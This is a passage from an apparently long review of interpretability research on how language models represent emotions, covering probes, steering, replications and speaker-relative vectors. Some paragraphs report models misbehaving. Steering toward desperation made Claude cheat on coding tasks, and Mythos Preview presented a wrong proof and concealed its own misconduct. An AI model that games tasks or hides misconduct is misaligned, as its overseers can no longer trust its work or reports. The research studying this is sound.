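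A text's vocabulary can also reveal its emotion. Tak and colleagues (2025) found that the information models use to infer emotions from written accounts is concentrated in the middle layers. They could transfer an emotion by copying activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Reichman and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of directions, shared across datasets, languages and model families, captures much of how models represent emotion. They could change which emotion a model perceived by moving its activations along these directions. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that experiments like these use texts containing phrases such as "I was devastated", so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "devastated".

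Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions through situations and behaviour alone. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. Each emotion appears in three unrelated settings, so a probe can't succeed by learning, say, to link bereavement with grief. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without the emotion.

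In all six models Keeman tested, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, a probe ranked every emotional vignette above every neutral text. Vivid but unemotional stories scored 0.04 on the probe, while emotional ones with similar sensory detail and sentence structure scored 0.999. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. Without emotion words, scores on this task were 1.1% to 1.9% lower in the larger models and 4.6% to 6.7% lower in the smallest.

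Copying activations from texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them helped the models name the right emotion, even when the copied activations came from a text about a different emotion. Keeman concludes that the activations carried one signal that something emotional was happening and a separate signal for which emotion it was. The first signal alone doesn't identify the emotion or the person who has it.

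*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) offers 192 texts of this kind in matched pairs, with a separate set of vivid stories that contain no emotion. But removing emotion words can still leave word-level clues, such as "urn". Hollowell tested how much such clues can contribute by using the static vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Hollowell averaged these over newly generated stories that followed the same design and ban on emotion words, then built emotion vectors in the usual way. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 for vectors from a late layer.

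Ordinary vocabulary therefore accounts for much of the map. Arousal was the exception. Its correlation was only 0.18 before the first layer but 0.67 in the late layer, so the model must compute most of it from context.

### Repeating the work on open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have to test these findings on models whose activations they can read. Hollowell followed the published method as closely as possible on Gemma-2-27B. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. They had each model write its own set of stories, then extracted vectors from both models on both sets.

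| Work | Model | Source of the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| | Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

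Van der Ben and colleagues report figures from whichever layer gave the best result and use a different set of human ratings, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, valence replicates well. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured distances between emotions instead of extracting vectors from stories, and they also found emotions arranged by valence and arousal in three other open models.

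The arousal result is less reliable. In both of the smaller models, the correlation at least roughly doubled when the stories came from Gemma, so it depends on the source of the stories. Hollowell matched Claude's figure but did not count this as a replication, because the correlation appeared only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

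The best layer also varies between models. On the Apertus stories, Gemma-4-E4B's valence correlation peaked less than halfway through the network and then fell almost to zero, while Apertus-8B showed no correlation until about halfway and then rose sharply. A researcher who used the depth chosen for Claude, about two thirds of the way through, would have found a clear valence direction in Apertus and very little in Gemma.

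Gemma-2-27B is a base model, with pretraining but no post-training. It was never trained to play an assistant, so its emotion vectors can't have begun as representations of an assistant's moods. This supports the view that pretraining gives a model emotion concepts it can apply to any character, and that the assistant later uses them.

The vectors worked less well as detectors. Hollowell ran them over 47,274 documents and found the token where each one peaked. For 90 of the 171 vectors, this was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens slightly more often, so the emotion vectors were only a little more likely to peak on meaningful words. For 36 emotions, the peak was the digit in an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". These emotions, such as gratitude and humiliation, tend to involve how one person sees or treats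 another. These peaks could be a quirk of the anonymised data, or the model could be storing emotions at names, as Pythia did.

Hollowell also gave the model 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and measured the emotion vectors at the end of each. The intended emotion's vector was never the most active. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's usual level, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time, but Hollowell discounts this result because the adjustment came after the stricter test had failed.

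Neither replication involved steering. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did intervene on two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They built directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with emotion labels. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger, compared with 53% and 54% for random directions.

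Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion directions and had the models classify tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, compared with less than one point when they removed random directions. But the emotion directions account for much more of the activations than random ones, so removing them changed the smaller model's activations about six times as much and the larger model's about 23 times as much. When they scaled the removal down so that it changed the activations by the same amount as removing random directions, the extra loss relative to random directions shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The same objection applies to the random directions that Tigges and colleagues used as a control, unless those changed the activations by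 a similar amount.

Even the effect on tweets may have little to do with emotions themselves. The emotion directions captured between 41% and 67% of a direction built only to separate positive from negative texts, so removing them also removed much of that general distinction. Also, the models were labeling strangers' tweets, so they had no user to understand or imitate.

### What accuracy and steering leave open

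Suppose a probe along a fear direction identifies frightened users perfectly, and adding the direction makes replies sound frightened. At least three kinds of model would produce these results.

One model recognises a user's fear without contagion. Its fear direction is active while it processes the user's message and inactive while it writes a calm reply. Steering still works because the direction can represent any character's fear, so adding it during the reply makes the assistant the frightened character. In ordinary conversation, without steering, the user's fear might never carry over into the reply.

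In a model with contagion, fear carries over from the user's message and makes the reply more fearful. The probe would be just as accurate, and steering just as effective, as in a model without contagion. Taking readings during the reply would help, but a fear reading in the middle of a calm reply could still reflect how the user feels. Keeman notes that Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that emotional information persists for hundreds of tokens.

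The direction might also represent danger itself, as in the Tylenol example. The probe would still detect frightened users, because they usually describe dangerous situations, and a reply written as if danger were near would sound frightened. Peiris (2026) makes a general version of this argument in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction for "running out of options" would look like a direction for desperation. Building vectors from stories about chosen emotions can't separate the two, because this method recovers anything that correlates with those emotions.

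Peiris cites results from Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. When the model tried to prove an unprovable statement, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial shortcut. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks these readings follow the model's situation, from having no way forward to presenting finished work. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so the episode fits an emotional explanation too.

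A steering result from Sofroniew and colleagues is harder to reconcile with functional emotions. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat on programming tasks more often, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, this time with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, the replies with the "desperate" vector added should have sounded desperate. People sometimes take desperate measures while sounding composed, but functional emotions are supposed to explain expression as well as behaviour.

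Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its own misconduct. Anthropic has published readings of these episodes using a different method, which show features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion readings stayed flat while those features were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something that matters for behaviour. If the emotion readings rose with those features, the emotional interpretation would gain support, but researchers would still have to show that the readings reflected the assistant's emotions and not those of the people it was deceiving.

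## Separate representations for the speaker's emotion and the other party's

A vector built from stories about one character can't show whose emotion it is measuring. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a second set of vectors from conversations between two parties with different emotions. This gave them separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, which makes the experiment more directly relevant than any other to the difference between recognition and contagion.

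### Two speakers and four kinds of vector

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the conversations. Each prompt specified a topic from the list of 100 that the team used for the stories, and two randomly chosen emotions, one for a person and one for an AI. The person always spoke first, and the conversation ran for 6 to 10 exchanges. It had to convey both emotions through word choice and tone, without using the emotion words or their synonyms. The team then relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and recorded Claude's activations on the transcripts.

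Because the pairings were random, the team could sort the activations by the human's emotion and, separately, by the assistant's. This gave four vectors for each of the 171 emotions:

| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Read during the human's turns** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Read during the assistant's turns** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Comparing the four fear vectors can distinguish three ways a model might represent fear. If the model represented a single mood for the whole scene, all four vectors would be similar. If it had one representation for the human and another for the assistant, the two vectors for the assistant's fear would be similar, no matter who was speaking. If it represented emotions relative to the speaker, the vector for the assistant's fear during the assistant's turns would resemble the one for the human's fear during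 the human's turns.

Claude's vectors fit the speaker-relative account. The two present-speaker vectors were highly similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker vectors, but present-speaker and other-speaker vectors from the same turns were nearly orthogonal. Still, emotions with similar present-speaker vectors tended to have similar other-speaker vectors.

The story-based vectors were closer to the present-speaker family. On 12 test messages, including the one about the dog, readings from the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors shared about 66% of their variance on average, though they agreed much less for "calm" and "loving". A high "sad" reading just before a reply therefore probably reflects the tone of the coming reply more than the user's grief, but the match is too loose to be sure in any one case.

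### What a right angle means

Researchers compare two directions *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The bars stand for length. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If it is 0, adding one direction to the activations does not change the reading along the other.

In the toy model with three activations per token, suppose the present-speaker direction for sadness is (3, 0, −1) and the other-speaker direction is (1, 0, 3). Their product is 3×1 + 0×0 − 1×3 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Readings along both directions while the model replies to the dog message could then separate the cases that a single sadness score mixes up:

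| Activations during the reply | Present-speaker sadness | Other-speaker sadness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 3) | 0 | 10 | The user is sad and the assistant isn't |
| (4, 5, 2) | 10 | 10 | Both are sad |
| (3, 5, −1) | 10 | 0 | The assistant sounds sad, but the model does not represent the user as sad |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither is sad |

A near-right angle between the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors is weak evidence on its own that the model represents the two separately. When a model has thousands of activations per token, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. With the 4,608 activations of Gemma-2-27B, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.015 of zero, so an other-speaker vector made of pure noise would also be nearly orthogonal to the present-speaker vector. The agreement across roles rules this out, because noise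 from the assistant's turns would not match noise from the human's turns or reproduce the layout of 171 emotions.

Low similarity can also come from how researchers build the vectors. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a prompt announces a test, keeping the tasks the same and changing only the wording around them. Two directions built with the same wording on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, even though they were supposed to represent the same concept.

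This problem affects some of the comparisons in Claude more than others. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors from the assistant's turns come from the same text, sorted by different labels, so a difference in wording between two datasets can't explain the right angle between them. But the story vectors come from a different kind of text, which may explain part of their distance from the other-speaker vectors.

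A cosine is also easier to interpret next to a benchmark. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. It compares the similarity between directions for different emotions with the similarity between directions for the same emotion built from different speakers' voices. For high-arousal emotions, the two similarities were almost equal, so the directions barely distinguished one such emotion from another. Steering with them did not reliably produce the requested emotion. In Claude, the benchmark is the similarity between matching vectors from the human's and the assistant's turns. Those vectors are highly similar, while the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors are not, so the difference between the present-speaker and other-speaker families is much larger than the effect of changing roles.

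Finally, orthogonal vectors can still feed into the same later computation. A model could represent the user's fear separately and then use that representation to make its own reply fearful. Testing whether it does this requires an intervention.

### Person 1 and Person 2

The similarity across roles suggests that Claude does not use separate sets of emotion vectors for users and assistants. The same two families of vectors also appeared when Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

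They also had the assistant tell the whole dialogue as a story at a user's request. The assistant's turn then contained all the words, including those of a frightened character and a calm one. The vectors still matched the originals, so the "present speaker" is the character whose lines the model is processing, even when the assistant narrates both parts.

Even after its label changes to "Person 2", the AI character may still talk about being an AI, because the dialogues were written for a person and an AI. Dialogues written for two people would be a stricter control because they would remove that clue.

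Evidence also suggests that models treat the assistant as special in other ways. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play a range of characters and tested which texts each character would recognise as its own. Some characters with a distinctive voice seemed to use the assistant as a reference point, but the assistant had no reference point of this kind. The unmodified model could also distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two.

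This is compatible with the emotion results, because a model can identify the assistant's writing and still use the same direction to represent the assistant's fear as it uses for anyone else's. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that Claude may have emotion representations specific to the assistant that their method missed.

### Steering after a neutral greeting

If the two families represent different things, adding them should have different effects. The team gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered up to 50 tokens of the reply with either the present-speaker or the other-speaker vector from the assistant's turns. The greeting has no emotional content, so any fear in the reply must come from the vector.

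| Emotion | Reply with the present-speaker vector | Reply with the other-speaker vector |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Says it doesn't know what to do or whom to tell, and asks for help | Tells the user "You're safe" and to look around |
| Nervous | Keeps wondering whether it should say anything | "Don't worry, I'm here to help." |
| Angry | Repeats a taunting fragment | Says it understands the user is upset, and apologises |
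| Loving | Says it cares for the user and wants to support them | Thanks and mourns an unnamed woman |
| Happy | Welcomes the user and celebrates their "new adventures" | Says it is thrilled to help, with emojis |
| Desperate | Begs to leave because its son is sick at school | Offers help, then tells the user to refuse its instructions |
| Surprised | Puzzles over an email address | Greets the user as a chauffeur at a car dealership |

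In the most important contrast, for fear, the present-speaker vector made the assistant sound afraid, while the other-speaker vector made it reassure someone else. If representing the user's fear were enough to make the assistant fearful, both vectors should have produced frightened replies. The results for "nervous" and "angry" follow the same pattern, and the other-speaker vectors make the assistant respond to the emotion without expressing it.

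The replies for happiness are harder to interpret. The other-speaker vector made the assistant sound happy too, which could be contagion, a normal response to good news, or the enthusiasm common in chatbot greetings. The unsteered reply was "Hello! How can I help you today?", so the vector added some cheer. Distinguishing these explanations would require the comparison described earlier, in which the user's mood changes but the news stays the same.

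The reply for "loving" isn't a good example of an empathic response either. Sofroniew and colleagues find sadness and gratitude in it and take these as a sign of compassion. But the assistant writes about missing a woman who held it close, which is an odd thing to say to an affectionate user. The reply expresses an emotion the user was not supposed to have, so it isn't contagion, but it also doesn't suit the user's emotion.

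Several other outputs made little sense. The other-speaker vector for "calm" produced breathless gossip about people who insist they are just friends, and the one for "guilty" produced what looked like instructions for a text adventure game. Even the reassuring reply to fear included the phrase "I'm here with me". Steering may not be the only cause, since the unsteered reply also went off topic after its greeting and began a new user's turn about a riddle. Sofroniew and colleagues describe clear behavioural effects for six emotions: happy, loving, proud, angry, afraid and nervous.

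The appendix prints only one reply for each vector, so readers can't tell how often the other-speaker fear vector leads to reassurance. Measuring this would take perhaps a hundred replies per vector, judges who label them without knowing the vector, and random directions of the same size for comparison. The comparison matters because when Khan and colleagues steered two small Qwen models with 50 random directions, the strongest changed the models' sentiment judgements more than a direction from negative to positive emotions did. The emotion direction had a larger effect than any of the 50 only after they removed patterns common in neutral text. A random direction seems unlikely to make a model tell a user that they are safe, but it could easily produce the chauffeur reply.

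Another explanation is that the other-speaker vector for fear represents reassuring someone, rather than the user's fear. In the dialogues, an assistant talking to a frightened person probably offers help and mentions safety more often than usual, whatever its own assigned emotion. A vector derived from the activations on those words could make the assistant reassuring when added. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vectors partly represent how the present speaker might react.

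Adding the vector and asking Claude how the user feels could separate the two explanations. If the vector represents the user's fear, Claude should become more likely to answer "afraid". If it represents only the act of reassuring, the answer should change much less. A second experiment would remove the vector while Claude replies to someone who really is frightened. Claude should then be less reassuring under either explanation, but it should become worse at naming the user's fear only if the vector represents that fear.

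### The vectors nearest to another person's fear

The same-emotion vectors in the two families are nearly at right angles, but vectors for different emotions can overlap. For the six emotions with clear steering effects, Sofroniew and colleagues listed the present-speaker vectors closest to each other-speaker vector:

| Other speaker is | Closest present-speaker vectors | Range of cosines |
|---|---|---|
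| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile, regretful, nervous, self-conscious | 0.355 to 0.298 |
| Afraid | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant, defiant, trapped, afraid | 0.268 to 0.205 |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated, annoyed, exasperated, weary | 0.331 to 0.257 |
| Proud | Amazed, surprised, thankful, grateful, astonished, pleased | 0.293 to 0.208 |
| Loving | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed, sad, worried, tormented | 0.297 to 0.212 |
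| Happy | Astonished, disgusted, horrified, surprised, shocked, amused | 0.304 to 0.205 |

Most of these emotions are plausible reactions to the other person. Someone may feel sorry or become docile when facing anger, and may be amazed by another person's pride. Fear is the only one of the six that appears among its own closest matches. Among these matches, valiant, vigilant and defiant suggest a protective response, while Sofroniew and colleagues take paranoid, afraid and trapped as a possible sign of contagion.

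This trace of contagion is small. The other-speaker and present-speaker fear vectors have a cosine of 0.205, so adding one unit of the first raises the reading for the second by about a fifth of a unit. It raises the reading for "valiant" slightly more, by 0.268 units, and the model's reply under this steering was reassuring.

"Paranoid" may not belong with contagion either. When the team sorted the 171 story-based vectors into ten groups, "paranoid" shared a group only with "suspicious" and "vigilant", so it could be part of the protective response. "Afraid" could reflect the danger itself, as in the Tylenol example. In the dialogues, the topic was independent of the emotions, but the writer still had to invent a reason for the person's fear. That reason could frighten the AI character as well.

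An assistant can respond harmfully to a nervous user without emotional contagion, that is, without becoming nervous itself. The vectors nearest to "nervous" are impatient, grumpy and irritated, and an assistant that recognised a user's nervousness but answered irritably could make the user more nervous. In the steering experiment, however, the other-speaker vector for "nervous" produced a kind reply.

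The results for happiness conflict more sharply. The nearest vectors include disgusted and horrified, yet the assistant said it was thrilled, so the nearest vectors don't reliably predict how the assistant will respond. A cosine of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a vector's squared length, and the other 91% may produce most of an other-speaker vector's effect.

### Arousal and valence

To look for a general pattern, the team calculated the arousal and valence that each other-speaker vector seemed to evoke in the present speaker. They took all the present-speaker emotions and averaged their arousal ratings, giving more weight to those whose vectors were more similar to the other-speaker vector:

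*A*ᵢ = Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ / Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the other-speaker vector for emotion *i* and the present-speaker vector for emotion *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the arousal rating of emotion *j* on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose the other-speaker vector for "panicked" has a similarity of 0.3 to the present-speaker vector for "calm", rated 1.5 for arousal, and 0.1 to the one for "alarmed", rated 6.5. If these were the only two emotions, the evoked arousal would be (0.3×1.5 + 0.1×6.5) / 0.4 = 2.75, which is fairly low. The actual ratings came from Claude and agreed closely with human ratings of 45 of the emotions.

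High-arousal emotions in the other speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the present speaker, and low-arousal emotions with more energetic ones. The correlation was −0.47, a moderate relationship that explains about 22% of the variation. If arousal were contagious, the correlation would be positive. Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern a possible form of "arousal regulation", since it could help balance a speaker who is too excited or too depressed.

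The correlation for valence was 0.07, so there was no meaningful overall relationship. But this calculation combines cases where the valence matches, as with amusement, and cases where it doesn't, as with love and grief. Some emotions could be contagious while others evoke their opposites, and the two effects could largely cancel out. A separate result for each emotion, like a row of the transfer matrix, would be more informative.

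Both correlations describe only how directions relate to one another, not what Claude does when it writes its own reply to an excited or despairing user.

### Problems with the dialogues

Random labels don't guarantee that both parties express their assigned emotions equally well. Claude has many examples to draw on when it writes a frightened person and a reassuring AI, but if the AI is supposed to be smug, Claude may soften the smugness or add some reassurance. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this problem. If it happened often, the other-speaker vector would partly capture the expected reaction, and the lists of nearest vectors would partly reflect how Claude tends to write.

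They reply that these habits are informative, because a model that expects people to apologise to angry speakers may also apologise to angry users. This is a reasonable argument about how the assistant is likely to react. It is less helpful for deciding whether the other-speaker vector represents the user's emotion or the response to it, since both would appear in the same text.

The writer also knew both emotions from the start, so the human's first message may contain hints about the assistant's emotion. Claude's activations on that message can't depend on the assistant's words, which come later, but they could reflect these hints. A researcher could check for such hints by trying to predict the assistant's emotion from the text of the first message alone.

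The dialogues would be better if people or several different models wrote each party's lines separately, with each writer seeing only the conversation so far and their own assigned emotion. Judges who did not know the labels could then check whether the emotions came across. This is especially important for the arousal result, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal pattern in ordinary emotion vectors depends heavily on which model wrote the stories.

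The method also assumes a single direction can represent each emotion in each position. Hollowell notes that such directions are poorly suited to linking an emotion to a particular character or to the person it is aimed at. Those links could depend on combinations of directions, or on information the model stores at earlier tokens and looks up later. With only two speakers, "other" always means the same party. But in a group chat, or when a user pastes in someone else's angry email, the anger detected in the "other" speaker might belong to any of several people.

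### Evidence from other models

A search in December 2026 found no replication of the two-speaker experiment on another model. Hollowell's replication on Gemma-2-27B leaves out steering and the results about the assistant. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to compare how different models arrange emotions. Hollowell cites Jeong's finding that differences in implementation alone can reduce the agreement between studies to almost nothing. A replication of the two-speaker experiment would therefore have to follow the original closely for a different result to be good evidence about the model.

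The steering contrast may be the result least likely to carry over to other models. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the Claude study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 messages, and their readings predicted the model's preferences much as in Claude. Unlike in Claude, though, adding the vectors moved preferences in the expected direction for only 3 of 35 emotions. Vectors for emotions associated with activities the model liked tended to lower its preference for the steered activities. Hong attributes this to safety training, because positive vectors made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly. The shifts were also small, at −4.6 points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile".

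There is some indirect evidence that other models distinguish the emotions of different parties. The pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found in 25 models responds more to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. In a follow-up test, users directed the same insults and harsh criticism at themselves. Average readings for the different kinds of harm, which had ranged from +0.25 to +0.70, fell to between −0.15 and +0.19, and each kind scored lower in at least 22 of the 25 models. The items largely reused the same wording, so the words alone can't explain the difference. In four sets of text embeddings, which mostly reflect wording, the gap between harm to the model and user suffering ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, compared with +1.03 in the language models.

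A speaker-relative representation would produce this pattern, because a user who berates themselves is the other party when the model is about to reply. A direction specific to the model's own pain would also produce it. The result therefore supports a distinction between the parties but doesn't show which kind the models make.

Bollepally and colleagues found that in 77% of examples, Llama-3.2-3B's activations matched the user's emotion less closely during the reply than during the user's message. The drop was largest for angry and furious users. Directions that represent the present speaker's emotion should show this drop when a calm assistant answers an angry user, because the speaker has changed. But the researchers did not build separate directions for the other speaker's emotion, so they couldn't check whether the user's anger was still represented in another form.

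Researchers could run the missing experiment on a base model, because the result with "Person 1" and "Person 2" doesn't require an assistant. If Claude inherited its emotion representations from pretraining, as Sofroniew and colleagues think, Gemma-2-27B should show the same two families of vectors on dialogues between ordinary people. If the families appeared only in the version of Gemma trained as an assistant, post-training would be the more likely source, and developers might have taught the model to give the reassuring replies.

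## Whether mood is stored as a fact about the user

The other-speaker vectors suggest that a model can represent a user's emotion while it writes its own reply. They don't show whether it stores that emotion as a fact about the user, as it might store the user's age or education. Such a record would persist through a change of topic and would not change with anyone else's feelings. Instead of keeping a record, the model could look up the user's mood in earlier messages whenever the next words depend on it, or it could represent only the emotional tone of the conversation, without linking it to anyone.

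### Probes for age, gender, education and class

A language model's user model is the set of attributes it represents about the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, partly because chatbots can tailor their answers to what a user seems likely to want to hear. They examined age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not mood.

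They had few real conversations labeled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to play users who were each assigned one. This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned age in 88% of conversations, gender in 93% and socioeconomic status in 95%.

The team trained reading probes on activations at the end of a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", which they added after the user's last message. They trained control probes on activations at the end of the message itself. The added sentence can make the model infer the attribute, so only the control probes test whether the information was already there. Control probes were only slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96% compared with 94% to 98% for the reading probes.

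Chen and colleagues then steered with both kinds of probe while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. They generated each answer under two opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which user. Before steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about transport to Hawaii. After the team steered socioeconomic status downward, it claimed there were no direct flights.

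The accuracies are less impressive than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on nothing but short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Words-only classifier | Steering success with control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

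The role-playing models had instructions to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute, so the text contained clues to it. Some of these clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat conversations, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

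Chen and colleagues noted that probe accuracy generally rises in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But by those layers the model has also had more steps in which to gather clues from the whole conversation onto its last token, so accuracy could rise even if the clues were only words.

The steering results are better evidence because the question stays the same while the answer changes, so the question's wording can't explain the change. They still leave some doubt about whether the model represents the trait as belonging to the user. A direction for low socioeconomic status might represent a user with little money or cheap things in general, and steering with either could remove direct flights from the answer.

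### What moves a mood probe

*What gives you away*, a blog post from August 2026, extended this approach to mood. It used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a probe for each of the four earlier attributes and a fifth for mood. The author took 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, and changed one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, using slang or switching to British spelling. This gave 520 minimal pairs, or pairs of messages that differ in one feature.

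Explicit emotional framing moved the mood probe by far the most, and emojis and slang also had large effects. A single emoji changed the predicted mood in 50% of the relevant pairs, compared with 25% for socioeconomic status and 15% for gender. British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five probes. When the probes were retrained on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and all 520 pairs were repeated, the ranking of effects was similar in every model, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original.

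These results don't show whether the probe detects the user's mood or the tone of the conversation. An emoji is evidence about how the user feels, but it also makes the text more emotional. Each test used one message from one user, so the user's apparent mood and the tone of the conversation changed together.

The post addresses the question in a remark about separate research. It says that the mood probe only partly distinguishes the user's emotion from the general emotional tone of the conversation, and that mood is not a strong user attribute like the others. The author's reply to a reader adds that the other four probes clearly related to the user. Neither statement comes with data, and the post doesn't link to the separate research or explain how the mood probe was trained.

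Even the probe for the user's gender is sometimes affected by other people the user mentions. Mentioning a sister or brother shifted its reading toward the relative's gender. The probe read the user as slightly more male after "My husband and I" than after "My wife and I", although it read the user as female after "I have a husband". Mood may therefore differ from the other attributes only in degree.

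To measure that degree, a researcher could start with the message "I'm calm and so is my sister", then make only the user terrified, and then only the sister. If *d*ᵤ and *d*ₛ are the resulting increases in the fear reading, a simple ownership score is:

*O* = (*d*ᵤ − *d*ₛ) / (*d*ᵤ + *d*ₛ)

The score is 1 if only the user's fear counts and 0 if the sister's counts just as much. For example, if the user's fear produced an increase of 3 and the sister's an increase of 1, the score would be 0.5, a partial separation. Even a good user model might score a little below 1, because a terrified sister is some evidence that the user is worried too.

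One of the author's examples shows how researchers could mistake another attribute for mood. A user asked for practical advice about staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the model's reading of the user's gender from 88% male to 90% female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the gender reading back to male, the focus on anxiety disappeared. A reply that seems to respond to a user's fear may therefore reflect a stereotype about women instead, though this is a single example and the gender direction may overlap with one for mood.

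### Tying an emotion to the right person

A model needs to tie each attribute to the person or thing that has it. Researchers call this binding. "The square is red. The circle is blue" contains the same words as "The square is blue. The circle is red", so a record of which words occurred can't show which shape is red. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, describe one solution that earlier researchers found. The model adds a pattern from a name's token to the attribute's token, and later tokens can find the attribute by searching for that pattern. In "Maria is calm but Tom is angry", "calm" would carry Maria's pattern and "angry" would carry Tom's.

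The 16 two-person scenarios from Sofroniew and colleagues test whether a model links each emotion to the right person. At the emotion words, readings for the matching emotion were high from the early layers onward. At a later reference to a person, such as "her", that person's emotion appeared only in the later layers.

General tone can't explain this result, because "her" has no emotional meaning of its own and both emotions appear in the same short text. The model must have retrieved the emotion that belongs to the person "her" refers to. However, the test is small, and its text states the emotions outright. It also concerns people the user talks about, so it doesn't show that the model does the same for the user.

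Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether models represent the user differently from invented characters. They used a game in which a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, implying traits such as calm, patient or brave without naming them. Qwen3-32B represented the trait of the character being described and the trait of the previous character with separate, largely unrelated patterns, much like the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors in Claude. In another version, the user and the assistant each spent one turn describing themselves. The model represented these self-descriptions the same way as descriptions of invented characters, and two larger models also did not treat them differently.

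These are lasting character traits, not passing moods. If the user's traits have no special place either, then the lack of one for the user's mood would not make mood unusual. The only asymmetry was that traits described in the user's turns stayed readable slightly longer than those described in the assistant's.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can read. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob also carry a copy of Alice's trait. When the researchers replaced the activations on Alice's tokens with those from a second list, in which Alice had a different trait, the model changed its answer about whether anyone in the first list had that trait. Replacing the activations on Bob's tokens in the same way had virtually no effect. Further steering suggested that the model does use the copy to determine whether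 neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. So a probe might detect a representation of a user's sadness during a reply even if the model uses it only for certain purposes.

### Beliefs have the same problem

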